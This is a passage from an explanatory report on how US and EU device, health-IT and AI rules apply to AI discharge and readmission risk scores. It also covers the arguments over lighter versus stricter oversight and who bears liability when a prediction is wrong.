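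Clinical notes usually satisfy the first two conditions, and FDA lists discharge summaries as an example of medical information. Risk scores satisfy the third less often. The National Law Review explains that, under its 2022 guidance, FDA treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which failed the third condition. FDA still holds that specific outputs fail it, but no longer intends to enforce its rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

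In FDA's examples, whether a tool is regulated depends largely on how urgent its prediction is. FDA would not regulate a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from ordinary clinical data, but it would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event within 24 hours. It would not regulate a tool that estimates the risk of death at 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it would regulate one that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation. FDA also classes as a device software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from data such as daily heart rate and blood pressure.

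None of FDA's examples mentions a general readmission score. A 30-day readmission score that helps a doctor arrange follow-up looks most like the examples FDA would not regulate, but a score for heart-failure patients is close to one that it does regulate.

The fourth condition may be the hardest for an LLM to meet. FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation results, and a notice of any missing inputs. In one FDA example, a developer trained a mammography follow-up tool on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The tool was still a device because doctors could not learn enough about its inputs, the independence of the test data or the variables that drove its advice. A prompted commercial model leaves similar gaps in what doctors can learn, and its written reasons may not reflect how it reached the score. A pipeline that links each extracted fact to its source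 note and then applies a simple published formula would have a better claim to the exemption.

### US rules for health-record software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a federal certification programme for record software, which has a separate set of rules. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", including the tool's purpose, training data, validation and maintenance plan. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks. The definition of a predictive tool did not depend on risk level or intended use, according to DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023), so it included readmission scores.

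A rule known as HTI-5 removes both those duties, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes. The rule was published on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from the GAO, the federal audit office. After that date, a hospital that wants this information will have to require it in the purchase contract. A hospital that builds its own pipeline will see little change, because the duties applied to makers of certified software for the tools they supplied.

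A federal nondiscrimination rule on patient care decision support tools still requires hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Health privacy rules also remain in force.

### European device and AI law

The EU's written rules are stricter. Its 2017 Medical Device Regulation counts software as a medical device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as the prediction or prognosis of disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, which requires review by an outside body. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A hospital that builds a device for its own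 use faces lighter requirements if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

The AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs outside review. The developer then has to manage risks, control the quality of its data and design the system for human oversight. The hospital has to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. These duties were due to start in August 2027 for AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. Either way, they did not yet apply to a discharge score in late 2026, whereas the device regulation already did.

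The table gives the likely position for five uses. Except where FDA has a matching example, the entries are inferences from the general rules.

| Use of the prediction | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of beds likely to be free tomorrow | Probably not a device, because the purpose is administrative | Probably not a device |
| 30-day readmission risk, with its basis, for a doctor planning follow-up | Possibly left alone | Probably a device |
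| Heart-failure hospitalisation, predicted from daily readings | Device | Device |
| Urgent alert that a patient is deteriorating and should not leave | Device | Device |
| Personal risk score with advice, shown to the patient or family | Device | Probably a device |

### Lighter rules or stricter ones

Supporters of lighter rules argue that much of the paperwork never helped a patient. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* notes that ONC cited a lack of evidence that the labels were clinically useful. Clinicians rarely opened them during care. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) argues that less compliance work gives developers more time for what hospitals need, and that lower barriers to certification will bring in more competitors. The government estimates savings of $1.55 billion, but this figure covers the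 whole rule, which also drops 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria.

Critics of the 2022 device guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the law and so held back useful tools, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). If every new version needed approval, a hospital might also have to keep using an old model long after a more accurate one came out.

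The case for stricter rules is that hospitals can't test software without information about it. Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments on the label opposed its removal, and that some said its main readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, not bedside clinicians. FDA also doesn't review many decision-support tools, so ONC's argument that safety is FDA's responsibility leaves a gap in oversight. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) criticize the process in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, calling it unusual that FDA made more than minor changes to its January guidance without first asking for public comment.

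The stricter side has the better argument on disclosure. A developer that has tested its model properly can describe the training data and results with little extra work, while a hospital has no other way to get this information. Large hospitals can insist on disclosure in a contract, but a small one may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. The argument for prior approval of every score is weaker. Approval can remove plainly bad products, but the worst failure in the NYU study occurred at one of four hospitals in the same health system, where only a local test would have found it.

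### Who answers for a wrong prediction

If a model labels a man low-risk, his doctor sends him home, and he returns two days later with sepsis, that case alone does not prove the model is faulty. Some low-risk patients return even when the model is well calibrated.

In the United States, a negligence claim would usually depend on whether the doctor and the hospital took reasonable care. The doctor can't easily blame the software, because the exemption from device regulation assumes that doctors use their own judgement and don't rely primarily on the tool. When a score is lightly regulated, more of the responsibility therefore falls on the person who signs the discharge. The hospital may be held responsible for choosing the tool, skipping local tests or ignoring signs that the tool's performance was declining. Its contract with the vendor largely determines how much of the cost it can recover.

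The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to bring claims against developers. It treats software as a product. An injured person must show that a defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A court can presume the defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

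In either system, a dispute will be hard to settle without a record of the notes the model received, the version that ran, the score, who saw it and what they did next. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to log the alerts that staff override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes. For example, in a Medicare pilot in which AI screens requests for treatment, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas. The approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, so people reversed more than half of the decisions not to approve. The public knows this only because the government kept records and a lawsuit led to their release.
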